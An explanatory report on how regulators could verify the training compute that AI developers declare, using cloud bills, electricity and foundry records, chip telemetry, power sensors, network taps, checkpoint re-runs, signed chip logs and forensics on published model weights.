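Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, and many developers rent them from cloud companies. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that regulators use these companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The companies would keep records of their customers' computing, verify certain facts about it and, in some cases, refuse service to customers that break the rules. Heim and colleagues think this is feasible because cloud companies already collect much of the data they would need when they bill customers and manage hardware.

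The simplest record is the bill, which should show 14.4 million chip-hours for the 10,000-chip run. In that time the chips could perform at most 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, running at full speed throughout. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁵. Both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the bill can't establish that this developer stayed below it. A bill is more useful for smaller customers, since anyone who rented no more than 4,800 of these chips for 60 days could not have reached the threshold with them, even at full speed.

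Erben and colleagues also say cloud records give an upper bound, but they calculate it with an assumed average utilisation, so it holds only if the run's utilisation was no higher than that. Calculating the bound at full speed is safer, though it still depends on the chip's peak speed. If the true peak of an unfamiliar chip were 500 trillion FLOP/s instead of 400 trillion, the largest number of chips that could not reach the threshold in 60 days would fall from 4,800 to about 3,850.

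A bill can also show hours that the declaration leaves out. If the same developer had rented 12,000 chips for 90 days, the bill would show 25.9 million chip-hours, which is 11.5 million more than the declared run needs. At 40% utilisation, those extra hours could have produced another 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to bring the total to 1.5 × 10²⁵. The developer may have spent them on failed experiments or on running finished models for customers, neither of which counts toward the total, but an inspector can at least ask for job records covering the 11.5 million hours.

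The cloud company can distinguish training from other work by looking at how it connected the chips. Tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network for several weeks are a sign of a large training run, whereas serving a model to customers usually requires many small groups of chips that work independently. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify jobs more precisely with measurements from individual machines, or estimate the amount of computation from the data traffic between chips. Both methods would need recalibration for Ascend or Trainium chips, because traffic per operation depends on the memory, the network and how the developer divides the model among chips.

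According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can't tell what data a customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data, so it can confirm the chips and hours used but not the number of tokens. They hope that "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. That would require support in the chip, and a verifier would have to trust the chip maker's implementation.

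### Who the customer is

The ceiling from a bill applies to one account at one cloud company. A developer can have several accounts, rent through subsidiaries or use several cloud companies. If it rented 4,000 of the example chips from each of three companies for 60 days, each company's records would seem to rule out 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips together could perform up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Adding up the bills requires knowing who is behind each account. Banks face the same problem, and "know your customer" rules require them to identify the people who ultimately own a client company. Erben and colleagues suggest similar rules for anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute, covering the customer's corporate structure, its owners and the purpose of the rental. Executive Order 14110 would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models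 and report the training to the government. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to domestic customers, because a rule that covers only foreign customers doesn't help a government find large training runs by its own companies.

The US export rule of November 2026 gives foreign data centres a narrower incentive to keep these records, because they need them to answer the chip seller's questions. This incentive doesn't apply to data centres that buy only Chinese chips.

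### When one company does everything

When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, no other company bills it for the computing. Google presumably has detailed internal records, because its engineers have to divide the chips among many projects. But Google might also want to understate the compute, and it keeps the records that could reveal this.

When Anthropic trains a model on rented TPUs, Google has its own record of the chips and hours used. A verifier could compare that record with Anthropic's declaration and would have two independent accounts of a training run on chips from outside the main vendors. For Gemini, there would be only one account, because Google both develops the model and operates the TPUs.

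Some developers fall between these cases because they have close ties to a cloud company, through investment or an exclusive contract. The cloud company does bill them, but it may profit from the developer's success and could lose an important customer by reporting a discrepancy. A verifier should give such a bill less weight than one from an unrelated company.

Heim and colleagues would treat a company's in-house computing division as a compute provider with the same duties as any other, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its usage internal. The division would then produce records in a standard form, and the company would risk a penalty for falsifying them. But the records still wouldn't be independent of the developer. For an independent check, a regulator would need someone from outside the company to inspect the systems that generate the records, or evidence from a firm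 that the developer doesn't own.

Integration can also hide the price of the computing. Financial auditors can trace the payment of a rental bill, but an internal transfer between two divisions may have no price, or one that the company sets for tax or budgeting reasons.

### When the data centre is abroad

Even an independent cloud company may have no duty to answer a foreign regulator. Most data centres are outside Europe, and a Chinese company that rents Ascend chips to a Chinese developer has little reason to send its records to Brussels. Erben and colleagues say the EU could either apply its law outside its borders or cooperate with the government of the country concerned. Cooperation is more plausible with the United States than with China, where most Ascend clusters are. Heim and colleagues warn that if only some countries adopt such rules, developers may move their training to countries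 that haven't.

A voluntary scheme could work sooner. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage developers to ask their cloud company for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. The developer needs access to the European market and so has a reason to cooperate, even if the cloud company has no European business. The cloud company could prevent alterations by sending the records directly to the regulator or signing them digitally. The scheme works best for honest developers. A refusal doesn't prove that the developer broke the rules, because the cloud company may have declined to provide the records, but it would be a fair reason to ask the developer more questions under Article 91.

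### Deriving compute from electricity

Every chip needs power, including one that its owner designed and never sold. At 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, the 10,000-chip cluster draws 10 megawatts. In 60 days, or 1,440 hours, it uses 14,400 megawatt-hours, which is 5.2 × 10¹³ joules. The formula for converting this energy into compute is:

C = E × F

C is the training compute in FLOP, E is the energy in joules, and F is the number of operations the system performs per joule. Dividing the declared 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 5.2 × 10¹³ joules gives about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule.

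An inspector then has to decide whether that efficiency, F, is realistic. F is the speed the chip achieves divided by the power it draws, so it depends on peak throughput, utilisation and power consumption. For an H100 or a TPU, the inspector can rent chips, train a similar model and measure all three. For an undocumented chip, the inspector has no trustworthy figure for any of them.

Using another chip's efficiency can reverse the result. If an H100 also drew 1 kilowatt in total and ran at 40% of its 989 trillion FLOP/s, it would perform about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the same electricity bill would imply 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold and two and a half times the declared amount. The developer could correctly reply that its chip is less efficient than the H100.

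Energy readings are therefore weakest at detecting understated compute, which is the false report a verifier most needs to catch. Understating compute makes a developer's chips look inefficient, as inspectors would expect of an unfamiliar chip with immature software. If the 10,000 chips had actually performed 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same electricity, their real efficiency would be 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, and the declaration would make it look about 30% lower. Nobody could tell that the declaration was false without testing the chip. Overstated efficiency is easier to spot, since a declaration implying more operations per joule than the best known chips can achieve would need an explanation, such as unrecorded energy use.

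LongCat-2.0 shows that this calculation may not reveal whether a declaration omits compute. At an assumed 1 kilowatt per accelerator, Meituan's 2 million accelerator-days would have used 48,000 megawatt-hours, and the run would have performed about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, little more than a third of the efficiency in the 10,000-chip example. The low figure could reflect slow communication between 50,000 chips, a power assumption that is too high, or compute missing from the declaration. A meter reading would correct only the power assumption.

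The meter also has to cover the same equipment as the efficiency figure. A laboratory test of one server would give about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule for the example chip. If the site uses 1.3 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the servers, because of cooling and other losses, multiplying the test result by the whole site's electricity use would overstate the compute by 30%. Any other jobs in the building would add to the error.

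A monthly electricity bill is usually too coarse to isolate a single training run. Hourly readings are more useful because a 10-megawatt load that starts and stops on the declared dates supports the declared duration. If the load continues for another 30 days, the developer has to explain what the chips were doing.

The developer may have calculated its energy figure from its compute figure instead of measuring it. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says developers may do this when they don't know a model's energy consumption. Converting such a figure back into compute only returns the number the developer started with. The *Model Documentation Form* asks for the method, so an inspector can tell whether the energy was metered. It also lets a developer enter "N/A" if a cloud or hardware company withholds critical information, although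 the developer must say what is missing. This exception will probably matter most for chips whose energy use is least known to outsiders.

### Purchase and foundry records

An invoice for chips can confirm how many a developer owns and, if it lists the exact part number, which version. It doesn't show what the chips did, so it gives only an upper limit on the compute used in any period. Companies sometimes publish their chip totals. Erben and colleagues mention Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. A total that large places no useful limit on a single run, since 350,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 hours.

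A smaller buyer's invoices can settle whether it owned enough chips for a training run. A company that has bought 2,000 chips can't have trained on 10,000 of its own, so the inspector would need to ask where it rented the others.

A company that designs its own accelerator may have no invoice for finished chips, but unless it owns a factory, it pays a foundry to make them. Foundries make chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon that they cut into many dies. The number of chips is roughly the number of wafers, times the dies on each, times the share that work, divided by the dies in each package. If a foundry delivered 500 wafers with 60 dies each and 60% of them worked, there would be 18,000 good dies, or 9,000 two-die chips. A declared cluster of 10,000 such chips would need an explanation. If 70% of the dies worked, there would be 10,500 chips, enough for the declared cluster. Foundries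 closely guard the percentage of dies that work, and it usually improves as they gain experience with a design.

One wafer order can supply several data centres and years of training, so wafer counts are weak evidence of how much compute a single run used. They are useful mainly because a separate company keeps them, even when the chip designer is also the cloud operator and the developer. Inspectors again have difficulty getting access. A government can make foundries under its jurisdiction report their orders, but a Chinese foundry that makes chips for a Chinese designer has no obligation to a European or American inspector.

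### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that no outside record contains, such as the number of training tokens or a phase of training the company did not declare. They can be a source even at a company that designs its own chips and owns its own data centres.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues recommend protecting employees of both cloud companies and developers, and leave open whether the directive is sufficient. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes the AI Office's tool for whistleblowers to report suspected breaches, which includes measures to keep reports confidential. Mätzler mentions a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies can report missing or contradictory documentation, but they will rarely know how much compute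 went into training.

Even a confidential report may identify its author if it gives exact figures, because perhaps only a few dozen people at a company know the full compute of a large run. An engineer at a data centre in China or the United States also can't count on a local court to apply an EU directive.

An employee's report can help the regulator decide which cluster or training phase to ask about under Article 91, even if it doesn't settle the compute figure. A single genuine log can also show that a set of figures is false, even when those figures agree with each other. The regulator still has to check the report, since an employee may misunderstand the counting rules or have a grudge. For example, someone who has seen an internal total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may not know that it includes failed experiments, which the Commission excludes.

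### Which records remain independent

The last column of this table assumes that one company designs the chip, runs the data centre and trains the model.

| Record | Keeper | What it can check | Does it survive vertical integration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Developer | Whether the declared figures agree with one another | Yes, but it is not independent to begin with |
| Bills and cluster configuration | Cloud company | Chips, hours and a ceiling on compute | No, only internal records remain |
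| Customer identity | Cloud company | Which accounts belong to the same developer | No, there is no outside customer |
| Electricity readings | Power supplier | Duration, and compute if the chip's efficiency is known | Yes, unless the company generates its own power |
| Chip invoices | Vendor and buyer | Number and type of chips | No, the company doesn't buy finished chips |
| Wafer orders | Foundry | A rough ceiling on the number of chips | Yes, unless the company also owns the foundry |
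| Whistleblower reports | Employees and contractors | Omitted phases, false logs, unreported clusters | Yes, if employees can report safely |

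## Measuring the run on site

An inspector with access to the data centre can read the chips' own sensors, attach independent ones, repeat part of the training, or collect signed logs from the chips. The developer usually has to agree to this, because the European Commission's powers barely extend to the cluster that trained a model. Most of the equipment must also be in place before the run starts. Meituan has already finished training LongCat-2.0, so an inspector could now only repeat part of that run, and only if Meituan kept the necessary files.

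### Counters built into the chip

AI chips report on their own condition so that operators can spot faults. On Nvidia's GPUs, software called NVML (the Nvidia Management Library) reports power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic with the rest of the server. These readings reveal nothing about the content of the model or its data, but they differ between training and inference (running a finished model) because only training has a backward pass and regular parameter updates.

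Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs covered ordinary training, inference, and non-AI work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. In another 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise what the chips were doing. They built a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to determine whether a 30-second stretch of readings came from training. It was right 98.2% of the time, misclassifying about 3% of the other work as training and missing about 1% of the training.

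The classifier's average accuracy fell to 95.2% on disguises it had not seen before, or 92.2% including disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. In the worst case, it caught only 43% of the training, on a disguise that used a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. This method is poorly suited to training a large model from scratch, so the weakness matters more for hidden fine-tuning than for a run near 10²⁵ FLOP.

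Training on several GPUs was easier to detect, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it even when it was disguised. But the largest setup had only eight GPUs, and all the experiments together used about 117 GPU-hours, which a 10,000-chip cluster uses in 42 seconds.

The classifier estimates whether a chip is training, but not how many operations it performs. It is therefore most useful for hours that the developer's declaration leaves out. Suppose a cloud bill for the 10,000-chip run shows 11.5 million extra chip-hours, and the developer says they were all inference. Even if that is true, a 3% error rate would label about 350,000 of those hours as training. At the declared speed, that is enough for about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the EU's threshold, so false alarms on this scale would not look like a large hidden run. This assumes that the errors are spread evenly, but a classifier that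 consistently misclassifies one type of job will be wrong for as long as that job runs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI chips. Ansari considered this kind of classification ready where the operator cooperates, but not yet where the operator may be cheating, because nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari published their test two months later.

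A verifier would have to retrain the classifier for an unfamiliar chip. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was over 99% accurate on a GPU model missing from its training data, but that data came from eight other Nvidia models with the same nine readings. When the training data came from a single consumer GPU, accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%, which is worse than chance. An Ascend chip differs from an H100 far more than two Nvidia chips differ from each other. For example, it has separate units for matrix and vector work, so the meaning of a "utilisation" reading depends on which unit it covers. The verifier would need recordings of many known jobs on the new chip. Anyone can make these on a rented TPU, but for an Ascend the verifier would probably need help from Huawei or one of its customers.

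### Who controls the readings

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company can take the readings itself, and the developer can't easily alter them. A developer with its own cluster controls the software between the chip and the inspector, and could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs three protections in that case: a path to the counters that the operator can't tamper with, a digital signature on the readings, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

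The chip's maker would have to provide much of this. Nvidia writes the counter software for its GPUs, Google for TPUs and Huawei for Ascends. Nvidia has little reason to falsify readings for one of its customers, but Google could be reporting on its own training of Gemini. The three protections would stop anyone except Google from altering those readings.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) use a GPU's timing and memory behaviour to infer whether it is active, without relying on the maker's counters or on trusted firmware, the basic software built into a device. The method gives statistical signs of activity, which are less informative than a count of operations. It also relies on features of GPU design, so a TPU or an Ascend would need its own version.

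### Sensors on the power supply

A verifier can avoid the chip's software by measuring the electricity that goes into the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that detects changes in current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models during training and inference, along with 25 non-AI workloads. Training stood out mainly because power draw dips briefly during parameter updates, when the chip spends most of its time moving data and does little arithmetic.

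| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine software readings, once a second | Current in the power cables, 10 million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight GPUs at once | One Nvidia H200 |
| Length of recording | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% (training or not) | 97% (training, inference or non-AI) |
| Detection of the hardest disguise when it was new to the classifier | 43% | 48–88%, or 98–100% with an extra rule |

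(Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as Rahman and Tajdari's average for unseen disguises, but the original paper gives 95.2%.)

The extra rule checks for the dip in power that an update causes. Gargiulo and Kulp added it to improve detection of this disguise, so the 98–100% figure is weak evidence of how well the rule would work against a new disguise. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. With a similar slowdown, the 10,000-chip run would take 83 to 195 days instead of 60.

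Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy barely fell when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so cheaper sensors may be good enough. But this probe detects only changes in current, so it can't replace a meter for measuring total energy. Inspectors would also need access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

The classifier doesn't use the absolute strength of the signal, which should make it easier to adapt to other chips. An Ascend may well show a similar dip during parameter updates, because the vector unit does that work element by element while the matrix unit is mostly idle. Only recordings from an Ascend could confirm this.

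### From sensor readings to operations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to use outside sensors to check whether the chips did any undeclared work. Each requires a reference profile of the chip, a record of its speed and power draw on known jobs.

The simplest way is to count the hours in which the chips were active and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

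hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

The chips in the 10,000-chip run were active for 14.4 million hours. If the verifier thinks a competent team could reach 50% utilisation, the declared 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP accounts for only 11.5 million of them. The other 2.9 million would be enough for another 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold. But if 40% is the best anyone can achieve on this chip, the declared training accounts for all the hours. The verifier can consult many published runs for an H100, but with an unfamiliar chip it can't distinguish hidden training from slow software. One suggestion in the paper is to help the developer reach the assumed efficiency, but between rival states that would mean giving away technology.

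A second way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the energy used by the efficiency in operations per joule, as with a site's electricity bill. Readings from sensors on individual servers or chips exclude the energy used by cooling and other equipment, but efficiency still varies with the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. Power sensors also can't separate the operations that count from recomputed activations, which the Commission excludes. If chips performed 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and repeated every forward pass, only 8.3 × 10²⁴ would count, but without recomputation all of them would. The sensors could therefore record the same total for a model below the threshold and one above it. An agreement could limit recomputation, but that would make training less efficient.

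The most detailed way to measure the run on site is to compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. The verifier learns that pattern by running the job on similar chips in a cluster it controls. This method could reveal that the chips spent the expected number of hours on different work, but it also depends the most on having the right chip.

According to the paper, outside sensors are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a substantial margin of error. Achieving the smallest errors would probably require a sensor on every chip, or millions of sensors worldwide. Sensors on each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

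### Tapping the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A network tap copies some of this traffic so the verifier can compare it with the traffic the declared job should produce. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, links between chips carry terabytes per second, and links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second. Even the slower rate would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps could keep only random samples.

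The links between chips are often proprietary, like Nvidia's NVLink. Tapping them would require changing the hardware, which would need the maker's cooperation. Taps between servers are easier to install but miss much of the traffic. Encrypted traffic is of little use unless the developer shares the keys. The paper also lists as an unsolved problem how to work out from the samples which program the cluster ran.

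*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping the connection between the data centre and the outside world instead. Traffic there follows ordinary internet standards whatever chips are inside. The device would calculate hashes of all incoming and outgoing data, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later ask for some of the original data and have it examined in a secure facility. If the developer supplied different data, the hashes wouldn't match. The device would also overwrite parts of the traffic in which someone could hide a message. The researchers have published a design and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

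The network tap is meant to stop a developer from secretly moving the results of undeclared work out of the building. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it would be hard to move without leaving a record. But the tap doesn't measure the compute used to train the model, and it depends on physical monitoring of the site to ensure that no other connection bypasses it.

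### Re-running part of the training

Sensors show that chips were working. A verifier can also check the developer's account of that work by repeating some of it. Developers regularly save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, so that they can resume training after a failure. The verifier resumes training from one checkpoint, using the developer's code and the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

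This procedure began as a way to prove that someone had trained a particular model. In 2023, according to Ansari, Yonadav Shavit adapted it for regulation. He proposed that firmware on the chips periodically save the model's parameters and compute hashes of them. The hashes could be stored or sent to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would then analyse logs from a sample of chips, using a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

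If the developer of the 10,000-chip run saved a checkpoint every two hours, the run would have 720 segments of 20,000 chip-hours each. Re-running 30 of them would take 600,000 chip-hours, or 25 days on 1,000 chips of the same type. If a tenth of the segments were false, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment were false, the chance would be 4%.

The second figure matters because a developer could present pieces of different training runs as a single run, with false records only where the pieces join. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tests that take little compute and can be applied to every segment, such as checking for abrupt jumps in the parameters or checking whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data, as real models tend to. The verifier can also require the starting parameters and the order of the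 data to be verifiably random, which makes a false record harder to construct. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments.

Re-running helps verify the compute figure because it checks the number of training tokens, which an inspector would otherwise have to accept from the developer. A genuine series of checkpoints leads from random starting values to the released model, so a developer can't simply delete part of it. The series doesn't include work that never changed the parameters, such as generating non-public synthetic data, which the Commission counts toward the compute figure. Reinforcement learning is also harder to check, because nobody can fix the order of its training data in advance.

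The verifier needs the developer's code, data and checkpoints, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. To address this, the paper proposes a cluster in which the verifier supplies and secures the chips while the developer controls what information leaves the room. Ansari rates the method as still requiring research and development.

### Why another chip gives a different result

Repeating a calculation on another chip can give a different answer because computers round each result to a fixed number of digits. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 again gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

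Multiplying large matrices involves adding thousands of products, and chips with different internal layouts group those sums differently, which produces tiny differences in the results. These differences accumulate over the many steps of training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows that models trained on different types of GPU end up with different parameters even with the same software, data order and random seed.

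A verifier can avoid most of this by using the same chip as the developer. That is simple for an H100. For an Ascend, the verifier needs the same variant and may have to get it from Huawei or from the company under inspection.

Alternatively, the verifier can use another chip and accept results within a set tolerance. An inspector can then repeat a TPU run on Nvidia GPUs, once the developer has converted its code. But the tolerance leaves room for false records, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged records that passed such comparisons. Setting the tolerance for a new chip also requires experiments on that chip to find how much honestly reported runs differ.

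Srivastava and colleagues propose recording the rounding instead. In their method, the developer calculates in 64 bits and rounds the intermediate results to 32. When a result is close to the boundary between rounding up and down, the developer logs the direction so the auditor can copy it. The researchers reproduced training exactly across three Nvidia GPU models.

Exact reproduction also makes disputes easier to settle. The two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints at the midpoint of the run, then do the same within the half where they first diverge, and so on. With 720 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the first disagreement.

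The larger of the two test models had 117 million parameters, and LongCat-2.0 has nearly 14,000 times as many. AI chips are also much slower in 64-bit arithmetic than in the 16-bit and 8-bit formats that developers use for large models, and some may not support it. The method would therefore take a great deal of computing time for the models that the thresholds target.

### What exact reproduction changes

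More recent work suggests that much of the apparent randomness can be avoided without changing the number format. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran ordinary inference software on Nvidia GPUs and got bit-for-bit identical results each time. The runs had to use the same GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together) and division of the model among chips. The only exceptions were a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

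Most of these conditions stay fixed while a model is running, so the developer would only have to log the batch size for each forward pass. The verifier would then not need a tolerance, because an honest developer's results would match exactly.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' results on an ordinary processor, and validated it on a full forward pass of a model with four billion parameters. Such a program requires knowing exactly how each chip adds and rounds. The A100's matrix unit, for example, adds eight products at a time and cuts off any digits that don't fit in a 26-bit window. Other researchers had worked out these details for Nvidia's chips, but somebody would have to do the same for an Ascend or a TPU, which is difficult without access to the chip. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that emulating an AI chip costs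 around 10,000 times as much as running it, so this approach is practical only for very small samples.

These results cover inference, whereas training adds a backward pass, parameter updates and sums across thousands of chips. Exact checks of inference would still be useful, because developers use inference to generate synthetic data and reinforcement-learning attempts, and that compute can count towards the threshold. The pattern of rounding errors also depends on the chip and its software, so a verifier with a reference chip could use the pattern to test a developer's claim about its hardware.

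Some developers are already adopting software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Cankaya notes that an early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the routines it developed for DeepSeek-V4. If developers used such routines for training on Ascends, a verifier with the same Ascend variant might be able to demand an exact match. A verifier using a different chip would still need a tolerance or an emulator.

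### Signed logs from the chip

A verifier could rely on the chip to record the work instead of repeating it. The maker puts a secret key in each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can then sign a statement of which firmware is running with its key. Checking this statement from a distance is called remote attestation. Firmware that the verifier trusts could log the code, data and number of operations for each job and sign the log. If the chip counted the logs it issued, the verifier could tell whether the developer had deleted any.

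Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, signed firmware and attestation. It also has internal counters for floating-point operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined adversary, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, but Ansari says the secure mode behind the attestation did not yet support jobs spread over several, although Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation.

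Purpose-built metering would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had it. Chips have room for the features, since one design with 10,000 small security blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but making them secure and getting them into use is difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. Manufacturers can't usually repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

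Only the maker of a TPU or an Ascend can build these features into the chip, and by default it also controls the keys that sign the firmware. For Gemini, a verifier could ask that outsiders examine the chip's design and approve the firmware, but Google would have to agree.

### When each side suspects a backdoor

Trust is even harder between rival states. American inspectors relying on signed logs from Ascend chips might suspect a backdoor, a hidden function that makes the chip produce false logs. China might suspect that an American monitoring device could steal models or sabotage the cluster.

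*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both sides use the same simple monitoring devices, with a published design that each has examined. Both could oversee the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. Sealed enclosures would show any later tampering, and physical limits on each device's connections would restrict what it could send. A power sensor is much easier to examine than an AI chip with billions of transistors, and technicians can add it to existing clusters.

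Inspectors could also examine a random sample of the AI chips. A laboratory removes the layers of a chip one by one, scans each layer with an electron microscope and compares the result with the declared design. If 1% of 10,000 chips had been altered, examining 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The examination destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each the sample would cost $9 million, plus laboratory costs.

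Such an examination could also determine the chip's peak throughput. The layout shows how many operations the chip can perform per clock cycle, and inspectors can measure the clock speed from a working chip's electromagnetic emissions. Multiplying the two gives a peak that doesn't depend on Huawei's datasheet. Inspectors would need to examine far fewer chips for this than to search for tampering, provided the chips are all the same variant.

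A chip that matches its declared design can still have a backdoor in the design itself. Huawei would have to disclose at least the parts that verification relies on, and experts would have to recognise anything suspicious in them. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

That is why their network tap needs no processor that both sides trust. Each side brings its own equipment, and a passive splitter divides the light in an optical fibre so that the developer can see exactly what the verifier receives. To generate random numbers, each side commits to a value before learning the other's, so neither can control the result. The tap works because the data has to travel through a cable that both sides can watch. But the arithmetic happens inside the chip, so counting operations still depends on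 reading the chip's own records, repeating the calculation, or estimating from the chip's power draw.

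## Inferring chips and compute from the published model

Anyone can download a published model and examine it without the developer's permission, even years after the training run. Its weights may still contain traces of the chip used to train it, and its test scores can be used to roughly estimate the training compute. Evidence about the chip would be useful because, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site come with no public indication of the training chips.

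On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit group Unemployment Labs, published a report on six recent Chinese models. He used only the models' weights to match all six to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200 and B300. He calls the method "checkpoint forensics", according to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*.

### How a chip leaves a trace

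Before training starts, software sets the model's parameters to random values. A generator produces these values from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same values. PyTorch, the most common framework for training on Nvidia chips, divides this work among many threads that run in parallel on the GPU. Each thread produces its own sequence of numbers, and the threads fill in the parameters in turn.

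The table shows the result for three workers and for four. A1 is worker A's first number, A2 its second, and so on.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four workers | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

Both rows use the same seed and sequences, but A2 is at position 4 with three workers and at position 5 with four workers. Someone who knows the sequences can therefore work out the number of workers from the positions of the values.

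On a GPU, the number of workers depends on the number of processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* gives 132 units for Hopper chips such as the H100, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. For large sets of weights, each unit runs 2,048 threads, which makes 270,336 workers on an H100, 303,104 on a B300 and 311,296 on a GB200. In this simplified picture, the first worker's second number is at position 270,337 on the H100 but 303,105 on the B300. The values before position 270,337 look the same on all of these chips, so only later values can distinguish them.

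Training changes most of the starting values. In the PyTorch forum thread *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, a user was told that the seed can't be recovered from a model's weights, partly because training has usually changed the weights people load. But some values survive. A language model has a row of parameters for each token in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve tokens that never appear in the training data. Training may leave those rows unchanged. Kasanmascheff explains in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that other weights keep a weaker statistical resemblance to their starting values.

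### The search and the physical tests

DePue didn't know the seeds, so he searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced the surviving values. With that many attempts, some combinations will fit fairly well by chance. According to Kasanmascheff, DePue's statistical model predicted that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. DePue also tested the settings he found on weights he had left out of the search, which guards against settings that fit only the values used to find them.

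He then ran PyTorch on real chips, using two DeepSeek models that he had found shared the same seed. The older one, DeepSeek-V3, dates from 2024. The figure for its surviving values comes from *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian report on the findings.

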